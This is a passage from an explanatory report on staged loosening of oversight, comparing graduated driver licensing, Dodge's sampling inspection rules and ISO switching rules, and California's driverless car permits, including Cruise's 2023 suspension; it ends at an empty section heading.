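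The change also discards some evidence about individuals. NZTA's *Moving to the new car licence system* confirms that people who have failed the old test can get a full license without passing it. A failed test is evidence at least as specific to the driver as a year without penalty points.

Some drivers have been trying to avoid the new condition. News Wire's *Driving test waits pass 80 days at some New Zealand centres* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report by the broadcaster RNZ, quotes a road safety group as saying that restricted drivers with recent infringements are rushing to take the old test before the six-month penalty applies. If the group is right, the drivers the condition was meant to hold back have the strongest reason to avoid it. Separately, in July the transport agency suspended or stood down 23 testing officers during an investigation into alleged bribery and fraud,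 and about 650 drivers were told to retake their tests.

### Time off for courses and practice

New Zealand's old rules also let drivers shorten the restricted stage by taking a course, from 18 months to 12 for those under 25 and from six months to three for older drivers. The new rules end this option but add a similar one to the supervised stage. That stage doubles to 12 months for drivers under 25, who can cut it back to six by completing an approved course or 60 hours of supervised driving, according to SunLive's *Full licence test scrapped for most Kiwis* (2026). Their fastest route to a full license still takes 18 months.

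A discount for taking a course lets people start driving alone sooner, which gives them more time to crash by any given date. Suppose two learners begin on the same day, and one drives alone after six months and the other after twelve. Eighteen months from the start, the first has driven alone for a year and the second for six months. Based on the California figures for people who started at 16, their chances of having crashed would be 14.0% and 7.6%, ignoring any crashes under supervision. The course would have to cut crashes by almost half to make up for the earlier start. Three and a half years from the start, the chances would be 30.8% and 27.7%, so a cut of about a tenth would be enough.

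Officials suggested the new discount in the 2024 briefing as a way to encourage practice. They advised against offering it unless the standard period rose to 12 months, and against any supervised stage shorter than six months. The final rules meet both conditions. The longer period will not affect everyone, since 62% of people under 25 who got a learner license in 2023 took more than a year to move to the next stage.

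Logged hours are in principle a better basis than elapsed time for relaxing restrictions, because they measure how much a learner has driven. An Australian and New Zealand review cited by the ministry concluded that 12 months was the best length for the supervised stage, provided that learners spent it practicing.

The evidence on requiring a minimum number of supervised driving hours is mixed. *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems* (Masten 2011) compared the main components of US programs. For every component except supervised hours, it found at least one setting associated with a net fall in fatal crashes among 16- to 19-year-olds. The Australian state of Victoria introduced a 120-hour requirement in 2007, and an evaluation found 19% fewer crashes causing death or serious injury among drivers aged 18 to 23 in their first year of driving alone. Victoria had also lengthened the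 supervised stage from six months to 12, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the hours. New Zealand will let learners complete supervised hours instead of spending longer in the supervised stage.

Sixty hours is also only half the 120 that NZTA recommends, and learners do not have to include night driving or any particular type of road. The learner records the hours in an app and the supervisor confirms them. The supervisor will often be a parent who would like to stop driving the learner around, so both may want the record to reach 60 hours.

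Course providers have a similar conflict of interest, because they are partly selling a wait that is six months shorter. The new rules let NZTA suspend providers or revoke their approval, and require them to reapply every five years.

### Fewer fatal crashes at 16, more at 18

The evidence for GDL as a whole is much stronger than the evidence for its conditions on individual records. Baker and colleagues studied fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers in 43 US states from 1994 to 2004. They compared calendar quarters when a state had a three-stage program with quarters when it did not, allowing for differences between states and years. The fatal crash rate was 11% lower with a program, and about 20% lower with programs that had at least five of seven common components. Drivers in their twenties showed no similar fall, which makes it less likely that safer cars or roads explain the result.

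The team left out the year before and the year after each new law, because teenagers might have hurried to get a license before the rules changed and those who already had one were exempt. *Nationwide Review of Graduated Driver Licensing* (Baker and Chen, 2007), a later study by two of the same researchers, associated the most comprehensive programs with 38% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers. The evidence that graduated licensing reduces these crashes is fairly secure, but the size of the reduction is still uncertain.

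Masten also studied older teenagers, using data from every state for 1986 to 2007. He published the main results with Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2011. They compared three-month periods when a state limited both night driving and passengers with periods when it limited neither.

| Age | Drivers in fatal crashes per 100,000 people a year | Difference with both limits | 95% range |
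|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.2 | −26% | −35% to −16% |
| 17 | 36.9 | −9% | −17% to +1% |
| 18 | 46.2 | +12% | +1% to +23% |
| 19 | 44.0 | +5% | −2% to +13% |

The increase at 18 offsets much of the reduction at 16, because 18-year-olds have more fatal crashes to begin with. On these average rates, a 26% fall at 16 is about 7.3 fewer per 100,000 people, and a 12% rise at 18 is about 5.5 more. Across all four ages the rate was 3% lower, with a range from 8% lower to 3% higher, so the study could not rule out that GDL had only moved fatal crashes from one age to another.

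Masten's own estimate of the total was more favorable. He credited special licensing systems with a net reduction of 544 teenage drivers in fatal crashes in the 12 years after the first US program. He attributed 470 of these to three-stage GDL, or roughly 40 a year across the country. Marshall said in UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers* (2011) that "GDL programs do work" but miss a chance to save more lives.

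Stricter rules did not always go with better results. Masten found the largest net reductions where the night limit began at 11 p.m., and where drivers could carry one teenage passenger instead of none.

Much of the benefit of GDL at 16 comes from keeping people off the road. Foss and colleagues counted only people with a license to drive alone and found a much smaller benefit. In California, the share of people licensed at 16 who crashed in their first year was 13.9% before GDL and 14.0% after it, although the three-year figure fell slightly. In North Carolina, the first-year share fell from 22.7% to 20.6%. They cite another 2014 study, by Zhu and colleagues, which estimated that about half of the fall in fatal crashes at 16 came from better driving. The total number of crashes is therefore weak evidence of whether people who complete GDL are better drivers.

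North Carolina's figures also show how a change in record-keeping can look like a safety gain. After GDL, reported injury crashes fell by 34% among drivers who started at 16, but they also fell by 33% among new drivers aged 25 to 54, whom GDL did not cover. The state had introduced a new crash report form in 2000 with different labels for injuries, and reports of serious injuries dropped immediately. Without the older group for comparison, the fall among the younger drivers could easily have been attributed to GDL.

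### Explaining the rise at 18

One explanation is that teenagers wait until 18 to avoid the rules and then start driving without the protection they provide. Another is that those who start at 16 get less practice under the limits, particularly at night, and so are worse drivers when the limits end.

The 2014 study gives little support to the second explanation. If GDL had produced less capable drivers, people who started at 16 should have crashed more in their third year, when most were 18. Among California drivers who had avoided a crash for two years, the share who crashed in their third year fell from 10.0% before GDL to 8.9% after it. In North Carolina it fell from 12.6% to 11.1%. But one version of the North Carolina analysis, adjusted for trends among older novices, showed crash rates up to 10% higher in the second and third years. Foss and colleagues thought the adjustment had created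 this effect, because older novices improve at a different pace.

The evidence on waiting until 18 to start driving is harder to interpret. Foss and colleagues found that people who began at 18 under GDL crashed about as often in their first year as those who began at 16 or 17, and less often later. They concluded that GDL had not created a problem among 18-year-olds. But this comparison is between beginners of different ages. Someone who starts at 18 instead of 16 has two years less experience at 18, which raises the crash rate at that age even if beginners are no worse than before.

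In the study, among people who got their first license at 16, 17 or 18, the share who got it at 18 rose from 26% to 35% in California and from 12% to 21% in North Carolina. In California, 4.5% of those who started at 18 had a crash involving injury or death in their first year. Among those who had started at 16 and gone two years without such a crash, about 2.5% had one in their third year. On these figures, replacing nine experienced drivers in every hundred 18-year-old drivers with beginners would raise these crashes at 18 by roughly 6%, half the rise that Masten found in fatal crashes.

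That estimate assumes that GDL caused the whole shift toward later licensing, which is doubtful. North Carolina was growing fast and gaining many immigrants. Foss and colleagues also mention other studies that found no notable increase in licensing at 18. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* (Tefft, Williams and Grabowski, 2014), a national survey, found that young people rarely gave GDL as their reason for waiting. Those who start late may also have less money, less access to a car or more fear of driving, so they are not a fair guide to what everyone else would do at 18.

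A more recent study from Ohio, *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (2022), found that new drivers aged 18 had the highest crash rates in both the first two months and the first year after licensing. Those who started at 16 or 17 had significantly lower rates. Ohio requires GDL and driver education only for people under 18. The researchers had no data on how far anyone drove, so the 18-year-olds may have crashed more because they drove more.

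New Jersey would be a good place to test the first explanation. When Foss and colleagues wrote, it was the only state that applied the full GDL process to new drivers aged 18 or older, so nobody there could avoid the rules by waiting until 18. If waiting explains the rise elsewhere, New Jersey should not have one. Extending the rules to older new drivers might still achieve little, because the 2014 study found hardly any effect even on people who started at 17.

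### Northern Ireland and Great Britain

Northern Ireland introduced GDL on October 1, 2026. The scheme covers new learners of any age, according to 4ni's *Kimmins Meets St Colman's Students Ahead Of Graduated Driver Licensing Launch* (2026). People who were already learning have until March 31, 2027 to pass their test under the old rules.

Northern Ireland's government cites the record of young drivers as a group. In 2024, drivers aged 17 to 23 held 8% of licenses but were responsible for 24% of collisions causing death or serious injury, according to Get Driving Test Ready's *Graduated Driver Licensing in Northern Ireland* (2026). Learners now need at least six months of preparation and a completed logbook before the practical test. After passing, they display an "R" plate for two years, and those under 24 face limits on passengers between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., according to 4ni's *Assembly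 Approves Graduated Driver Licensing For October Rollout* (2026).

The package also loosened one rule by removing the 45-mile-an-hour limit for learners and new drivers. Learners can now practice at the speeds they will drive at later, while someone is still supervising them.

England, Scotland and Wales remain under separate rules. In the Auto Express article *Extra restrictions on young drivers as UK's first graduated licence scheme launches*, Jervis asked whether they would follow Northern Ireland. Northern Ireland's scheme could give them evidence from nearby roads, but its first new drivers will not finish their two years with an "R" plate until 2029.

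## Factory inspection: from checking every item to checking a sample

A licensing authority has few crashes to count for any one driver, but a factory may make thousands of identical items a day, and an inspector can check each one before it leaves. Statisticians can therefore calculate exactly how many defects a relaxed inspection rule will let through. Harold Dodge of Bell Laboratories published such a rule for continuous production lines in 1943. According to ASQ, a society for quality professionals, Dodge advised anyone who wanted a method used to keep it simple.

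Under Dodge's rule, the inspector checks every item until i in a row are good, then checks only a random fraction f. If a sampled item is defective, the inspector immediately returns to checking every item until i in a row are good again. The i good items are the required exposure, the move to sampling is the loosening step, and the return to full checking after a single defect is the tightening rule. That return is automatic, whereas the FAA has to decide whether a record of engine shutdowns has become bad enough to act on.

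### How many defects get through

*Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) gives Dodge's formulas. Suppose each item is defective with probability p, independently of the others, the inspector recognizes every defect among the items checked, and the factory replaces each defective item with a good one. Let q = 1 − p.

Let u(k) be the average number of items it takes to get k good ones in a row. To reach k + 1, the inspector has to check one more item, and with probability p it is defective and the count starts again from zero. So u(k + 1) = u(k) + 1 + p × u(k + 1), which simplifies to u(k + 1) = (u(k) + 1)/q. Starting from u(0) = 0, the average length of a spell of full inspection is

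u = 1/q + 1/q² + … + 1/q^i = (1 − q^i)/(p q^i)

Sampling ends when the inspector checks an item that turns out to be defective. The chance of this is fp for each item produced, so sampling lasts for v = 1/(fp) items on average. The inspector checks all of the first u items and a fraction f of the next v, so the share inspected is

F = (u + fv)/(u + v) = f/(f + (1 − f)q^i)

Only unchecked items can leave with a defect, so the share of output that is defective after inspection is p(1 − F). The table gives the results for i = 100 and f = 0.1.

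| Defect rate before inspection | Average items in full inspection | Average items in sampling | Share inspected | Defects passed, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 105 | 10,000 | 10.9% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 173 | 1,000 | 23.3% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 327 | 500 | 45.6% | 1.09% |
| 2.5% | 463 | 400 | 58.3% | 1.04% |
| 5% | 3,358 | 200 | 94.9% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 376,000 | 100 | 99.98% | 0.002% |

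Undetected defects peak at just under 1.1% of output, when about 2.1% of the items made are defective. A worse process spends so much time under full inspection that few of its defects go undetected. A manufacturer can therefore choose i and f to meet a limit on outgoing defects without knowing p.

By the rule of three, the hundred good items only rule out defect rates above about 3%, so they do not by themselves show that the process is good enough. A process with a 2% defect rate will produce 100 good items in a row 13% of the time. The limit holds because sampling never stops and a single defect brings back full inspection.

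At high defect rates, the inspector ends up sorting the factory's bad output. With 10% defective, the inspector would have to check 376,000 items on average to find 100 good ones in a row. A later US military standard, MIL-STD-1235C, dealt with this by limiting how long each spell of full inspection could last. At the limit, the inspector stopped until someone had corrected the process.

### A process that turns bad when sampling starts

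During sampling, each defect has a one in ten chance of being among the items checked. On average the process makes ten defects before the inspector finds one, so nine get through, whether defects are rare or common. Dividing those nine by the average length of a full cycle gives the share of output passed as defective:

defects passed = (1/f − 1)/(u + v)

At a 2% defect rate this is 9/(327 + 500), or 1.09%, as in the table. If the defect rate p is constant, a process that makes its ten defects quickly also takes longer to produce 100 good items in a row, so the cycle stays long.

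Now let the defect rate change. Suppose every item is good during full inspection and every item is bad as soon as sampling starts. Full inspection then takes exactly i items, and sampling lasts 1/f items on average, until the inspector picks one. The share passed becomes

(1/f − 1)/(1/f + i) = 9/110 ≈ 8.2%

This is over seven times the limit for a constant process. It is also the worst possible long-run result, because no cycle can be shorter on average than i good items followed by 1/f bad ones.

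Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz noticed in 1945 that Dodge's limit could fail when quality varied. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the rule still guarantees a limit even when the defect rate varies, but the limit is different from Dodge's. Hryniewicz gives it as (1 − f)/(1 + if), which is the expression above with top and bottom multiplied by f.

Critics have called this worst case unrealistic. According to Hryniewicz, White showed in 1965 that it describes a process run by an all-knowing "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector. A fault such as a worn drill bit doesn't depend on whether anyone is sampling. In 1964 Hillier had proposed a more natural case, in which a process runs at an acceptable level and then suddenly gets worse. After one such change, about nine defects get through on average before the inspector finds one, however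 bad the process becomes. To reach 8.2%, the process would have to fail and recover in step with every change in inspection.

However, production workers can often see whether every item is being checked, and may take less care when it isn't. Suppose the defect rate is 0.5% under full inspection and 5% under sampling, and that full inspection lasts 130 items on average and sampling 200. Then, even without a demon, an average of 9 defective items would pass in every 330, or 2.7%, which is two and a half times the supposed limit.

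About one in 20 sampled items would be defective, so the audit sample would eventually reveal the difference. A record made only under full inspection would not reveal it, which is the problem Taneja and Weber raised about records of human-approved actions.

The sample also has to be unpredictable. Hryniewicz lists checking every nth item as one acceptable method, but if n is ten, a worker who knew which item would be checked next could let defects through in the other nine indefinitely. Boeing's alternating weeks had a similar weakness.

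### Requiring a longer clean run or a larger sample

| Rule | Most defects passed, constant process | Most defects passed, any process | Share inspected at a 0.1% defect rate | Share inspected at a 1% defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i = 100, f = 0.1 | 1.09% | 8.2% | 10.9% | 23.3% |
| i = 200, f = 0.1 | 0.55% | 4.3% | 12.0% | 45.3% |
| i = 100, f = 0.2 | 0.71% | 3.8% | 21.7% | 40.6% |

Doubling the clean run to 200 items roughly halves both limits. It adds little work when the process is very good, but nearly doubles the work at a defect rate of 1%. The longer run doesn't reduce the number of defects that get through once sampling has begun, which still averages nine each time.

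Doubling the sample cuts those nine defects to four. This helps less than doubling the clean run when the process is constant, but slightly more when the process turns bad as soon as inspection loosens. It also requires about twice as much inspection, even when almost nothing is wrong. If f stayed at 0.1, the clean run would have to exceed 800 items to bring the worst case down to 1.1%.

Checking a larger share of items also catches a sudden change sooner. Dodge chose f by limiting the chance that sampling would miss every defect in the next N items after the defect rate jumped to an unacceptable level r. That chance is (1 − fr)^N. If the rate jumps to 10%, checking a tenth of the next 100 items has a 37% chance of finding no defects. Checking a fifth of them cuts that chance to 13%.

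The costs of inspection give another reason to care about changing processes. Let c be the cost of checking an item, s the cost of letting a defect through and r the cost of repairing one that the inspector finds. Checking an item is worthwhile if its chance of being defective exceeds

c/(s − r)

If a check costs $1, an escaped defect $110 and a repair $10, the break-even defect rate is 1%. If the rate is constant, a factory should check nothing when it is below 1% and everything when it is above. Sampling is the cheapest policy only if the rate may cross the break-even point. Dodge derived his limit for a constant process, so a factory that meets his assumption has no economic reason to sample.

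### Softer and stricter responses to a defect

Returning to full inspection after one defect can disrupt a factory, because it has to find extra inspectors at short notice and may not need them for long. In 1951 Dodge and Torrey proposed that the inspector continue sampling after a first defect and return to full inspection only if another turned up soon afterward, usually within the next i items checked. At a defect rate of 0.1% and i = 100, about nine out of ten defects would not trigger full inspection. But if every item became defective, an average of 18 defects would get through before full inspection resumed, instead of nine.

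In Lieberman and Solomon's (1955) plan, inspection loosens in several steps, as it does in Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions. The inspector might check half the items, then a quarter, then an eighth, moving to the next level after each run without defects and back one level after each defect. Other statisticians proposed a stricter version in 1957, in which a defect at any level brings back full inspection. If a process failed suddenly after a long good record, moving back one level at a time would leave most of its output unchecked for longer.

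The inspector can also look back at items that have already passed. Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959), in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, studied several changes to what happens when a sampled item is defective. In one, the inspector checks one random item from each group of 1/f items and, if it is bad, checks the rest of the group before returning to full inspection. For i = 100 and f = 0.1, their formula puts the worst case at just over 5%, compared with 8.2% under Dodge's rule. That worst case comes from a process that makes about two bad items in every ten, because the inspector would always catch a group that was entirely bad.

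The US military standard *MIL-STD-1916* requires inspectors to look further back when a defect is critical, checking everything made since the last item found to be good. They can do this only if those items are still within reach. The standard also requires a return to full inspection, even if no defect has been found, when production stops for more than three operating days or when the items no longer have the same design and stable production conditions. In those cases, the earlier record may be poor evidence of the quality of what the factory is making now.

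### Switching rules for batches

Buyers often receive goods in batches. An inspector takes a random sample from each batch, and the number of defects in the sample determines whether the buyer accepts the whole batch. Tables for this kind of inspection began with the US military's MIL-STD-105. After the military withdrew that standard, the tables continued in a US civilian standard, Z1.4, and an international one, ISO 2859-1 (Vandenbemden, 2026, *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*).

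These standards have three main levels of inspection. A supplier starts on normal inspection. Tightened inspection makes it harder for a batch to pass, and reduced inspection uses smaller samples. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* lists the triggers for moving between them:

| Change | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | 2 rejected batches within 5 or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | 5 accepted batches in a row |
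| Normal to reduced | A switching score of at least 30 |
| Reduced to normal | 1 rejected batch |
| Tightened to no further sampling | 5 rejected batches while on tightened inspection |

The switching score is a running measure of how well a supplier's batches do under normal inspection. The third edition of the international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), lists no change to these triggers among its main revisions.

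Waiting for a second rejection allows for bad luck. If each of a good supplier's batches has a 95% chance of acceptance, the chance of at least two rejections in five batches is about 2%. If the chance of acceptance falls to 70%, the chance of at least two rejections rises to 47%. A supplier on reduced inspection, however, returns to normal inspection after a single rejection.

Under the rule in the last row of the table, the buyer can stop accepting goods based on samples until the supplier has improved its process. But under Dodge's rule, a bad factory could keep inspecting every item indefinitely. The ISO standard relies on the "economic and psychological pressure" of rejected batches to make suppliers improve. A supplier that changes nothing after moving to tightened inspection is very likely to reach the point where acceptance by sampling stops.

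Tightening is automatic, but loosening is at the discretion of a "responsible authority". A good record only makes a supplier eligible for less inspection.

The final draft of the new edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025) allows the responsible authority to be the buyer, an independent body or the producer itself. A producer in that role could grant itself less inspection. Automatic tightening is a safeguard only if the producer records its rejected batches honestly.

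The 2026 edition also added an option to skip whole batches. In the draft, a supplier is eligible if its last ten batches met set criteria and its own quality controls are satisfactory. The inspector then checks two batches in five, chosen at random, and the buyer accepts the rest without inspection. Because the choice is random, the supplier cannot take care over only the batches that will be checked. A sudden failure can still go undetected for several batches. The chance that the inspector skips three bad batches in a row is about 0.6³, or 22%.

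### Missed defects and defects that nobody can repair

Dodge's 1.1% limit no longer holds if the inspector sometimes misses a defect. If the inspector catches 90% of the defects among the items checked, with i = 100 and f = 0.1, a process with a 2% defect rate would leave 1.27% of output defective after inspection, instead of 1.09%. At a 20% defect rate, the inspector would be checking nearly everything but still missing a tenth of the defects, so 2% of output would be defective. At a 50% defect rate, the figure would be 5%. Once nearly every item is being checked, the share of defects passed keeps rising as the process gets worse, because full inspection no longer catches them all. The 2026 ISO edition has a separate clause on inspection errors.

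Full inspection is also practical only if testing leaves the item usable. Mikami (1956), in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*, noted that Dodge's rule suits only non-destructive inspection. If a cartridge has to be fired to test it, testing every cartridge leaves none to deliver. Mikami's alternative never requires full inspection. The inspector tests a sample from each batch, rejects the batch if any sampled item fails, and changes the sample size as the record improves or worsens.

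The calculations also assume that the factory can correct the defects the inspector finds. ASTM (2011), a standard for continuous sampling, measures outgoing quality after the factory has replaced any defective items with acceptable ones. Discarding defective items without replacing them raises the worst case in the example only slightly, from 9/110 to 9/109. It matters far more whether the inspector checks items before customers receive them. Later checks can still measure the defect rate and trigger full inspection, but the defective share of the items customers receive is then p rather than p(1 − F).

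## Driverless car permits in California

A driverless car makes its mistakes on public roads, whereas a factory inspector can pull out a bad item before a customer receives it. California removes the human driver in stages. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first lets a company test with a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel and takes over when necessary. The next permit allows tests with nobody in the driver's seat, and the last allows commercial service. The safety driver is the mandated check, so the main relaxation is the move to driverless testing.

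Rules for testing with a safety driver took effect in September 2014, and the DMV could issue permits for driverless testing and public use from April 2, 2018, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. To get a public use permit, a company had to certify that it had tested the vehicle and was satisfied that it was safe, as PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018) reported.

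### The rules adopted in 2026

On April 28, 2026, California adopted minimum test distances of 50,000 miles per phase for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, puts the required total at 100,000 miles for a car and a million for a heavy truck before a company can run either commercially without a driver.

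| Permit | Agency | Record for cars | Record for heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | Tests under controlled conditions | Tests under controlled conditions |
| Testing without a driver | DMV | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 500,000 miles with a safety driver |
| Driverless commercial service | DMV | Another 50,000 miles without a driver | Another 500,000 miles without a driver |
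| Robotaxi service | Public Utilities Commission | Separate requirements, which the 2026 rules leave unchanged | Not applicable |

Each DMV application must also include a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk, with a description of the supporting evidence. The DMV may ask outside experts to review the safety case.

Cars must complete all their minimum miles in California. For each phase, trucks can complete up to 400,000 of the required 500,000 miles outside California, if the roads, speeds and climate are comparable. The difference is reasonable, since freeways in different states resemble each other more than San Francisco resembles other cities.

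A company that wants to change where or how its cars operate generally needs another 25,000 miles of testing, half the 50,000 required originally. The rule counts a fleet's miles without tying them to a version of the software, so several versions may have driven the original 50,000. Companies have to name the version when they apply, but the DMV calls it only a marker in time because versions change so often.

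Self-driving heavy trucks could not get a permit in California before 2026. The DMV issued the first test permits to Aurora and Kodiak in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to repeal the rules allowing them, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026). By late September, Kodiak was carrying produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver at the wheel, according to *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot* (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026).

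### What 50,000 miles can show

The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that the 50,000-mile figure comes from the test data of companies that already had driverless permits. The figure holds newcomers to those companies' earlier practice. The DMV did not calculate it from a target crash rate, so the calculation does not show that the earlier practice was safe enough.

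By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a given kind of event shows only that such events happen less than about once every 17,000 miles. Human drivers do far better than that. The table uses the national rates in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organization RAND. The last column is for a hypothetical car ten times as dangerous as the average human driver.

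| Event | Human rate | Clean miles needed to show parity | Chance that the dangerous car has none in 50,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reported to police | 1 in 526,000 miles | 1.6 million | 39% |
| Injury | 1 in 1.3 million miles | 3.9 million | 68% |
| Death | 1 in 92 million miles | 275 million | 99.5% |

The comparison is rough because the national figures include freeways and leave out the many unreported minor crashes. But better data would not close the gap, since even the truck threshold is less than a third of the distance needed for reported crashes.

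Driving 50,000 miles can reveal a very bad system. A car that averages one crash every 10,000 miles has a 99% chance of crashing at least once over that distance. But the clauses that set the distances give no maximum crash rate, so a company with several crashes could still apply. The DMV says it will not rely on mileage alone and will judge each application as a whole. To allow commercial service, it must find that the car poses no "unreasonable risk". Covington points out that the rules do not define this term.

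Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Showing that driverless cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would take billions of miles. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before putting them into service.

Commercial fleets have since driven far more miles than test fleets could. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reported 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel through September 2025. That is over 30 times the distance needed for a comparison on injuries, but less than half of the 275 million miles needed for a comparison on deaths. Even 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to 578 million. Waymo's cars have already been in fatal crashes, including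 one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo.

The evidence that could justify removing the driver therefore arrived only after regulators had allowed companies to remove the driver.

### Counting failures short of a crash

California collects data on precursor events, as the FAA does with engine shutdowns. Applicants report hard braking and system failures. Before commercial service, they also report each time a driverless car stopped in a traffic lane and a person had to drive or retrieve it. If hard braking happened once in 5,000 miles, 50,000 miles would contain about ten cases, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. Unlike the FAA, California sets no ceiling for any of these events in its permit clauses.

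The companies influenced which events they must report to the California DMV. Under the old rules, they reported every disengagement, meaning any time the automated system switched off, even as a precaution. The DMV at first proposed to keep asking for disengagements, but the industry opposed this. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the agency replaced them with system failures because disengagements had given it no meaningful insight into safety. A takeover now counts as a system failure only if the driver is responding to a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably.

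Disengagement counts were a poor measure because a company that told its drivers to take over early would look worse than a reckless one. But the new definition may leave out important cases. If the software works as designed but misjudges a cyclist's path, and the safety driver brakes in time, it is unclear whether that counts as a malfunction, and the company makes the first judgment.

Crashes that a safety driver prevented matter because the DMV is deciding whether to remove that driver. A clean record with a safety driver may be partly the driver's work, a problem Taneja and Weber also found in records of human-approved actions. A more useful count would include every takeover that prevented a crash. Companies could estimate this by simulating what the car would have done without the takeover, and outside experts could check a random sample of the simulations.

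The DMV made other concessions after public comment. It dropped a requirement to explain the cause of each hard-braking event, and another to submit important changes to the safety case within ten business days. It kept two-year test permits instead of moving to annual ones. Each change saves the companies work but gives the DMV less information, although it can still ask about particular incidents. These concessions are not good evidence of regulatory capture, because the 2026 rules require much more than the 2018 rules did. But the companies still produce nearly all the data, and in 2025 the DMV wrote that its approach "preserves the self-certification model".

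Police provide one record that the companies do not control. Since July 1, 2026, officers have been able to send a company a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, though, as with New Zealand's penalty points, an officer has to see the offense. The company has 72 hours to respond.

### Cruise in 2023

On August 10, 2023, the Public Utilities Commission voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city had objected and, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC* (2023), had asked the commission to set safety requirements first and expand the service incrementally. Its fire department had complained about driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews.

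The DMV had since 2021 received reports of cars stopping in the road, but it did not require companies to report these stops. The commission therefore voted without a full count of the failures that most worried the city. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed.

On the night of October 2, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles an hour. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise met DMV and highway patrol officials on October 3 and showed them video that ended at the first stop, but did not mention that the car had moved again.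 The DMV learned this from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on October 13.

Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play all of it to regulators but had probably run into connection problems. It found that they had relied on the video to show what happened and had not pointed out the dragging, although many Cruise employees already knew about it. The dragging was the fact that most affected the DMV's assessment of the car. The firm did not find that staff had intended to deceive regulators.

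On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cited unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information, and set no end date for the suspension. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. The Public Utilities Commission then suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers, as KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reported, and Cruise stopped its robotaxis nationwide.

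In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the commission and $1.5 million to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It also admitted giving NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. These penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were tiny beside the billions that General Motors had spent on Cruise, and losing the permits mattered far more. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

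### Haste, concealment and the permit rules

The August vote was hasty. The commission opened the whole city at all hours in one step, when it could have gradually increased the number of cars or the hours of service and watched how often cars blocked the road. But haste does not fully explain the October collision. Cruise already had a DMV permit for commercial service, and a slower expansion would have put fewer cars on the road without correcting the fault. It is so rare for a pedestrian to be hit by another vehicle and then trapped under a driverless car that no plausible mileage requirement would have revealed how the software would respond. A test of that situation could have revealed it, but only if someone had thought to run one.

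The concealment came afterward, at the October 3 meeting and in the report to NHTSA. For at least ten days, the DMV lacked the footage it needed to judge whether other Cruise cars might do the same.

Once the DMV knew the facts, the permit rules let it suspend a permit immediately on the basis of a single event, and a request for a hearing would not delay the suspension. An airline that exceeds its limit for engine shutdowns gets much more leeway. The rules also made misrepresentation a separate ground for suspension, which gives companies a strong reason to be candid if they expect regulators to find out.

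The DMV had difficulty finding out what had happened because it depended on Cruise's own video. The 2026 rules give the DMV formal powers to request information. They also require companies to send it the crash reports they submit to NHTSA, but that would not have helped here, since Cruise's report to NHTSA had the same omission. A more reliable rule would require a company to hand over complete, unedited footage of any injury crash within a day or so.

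The new rules give the DMV formal options short of suspension. It can now limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

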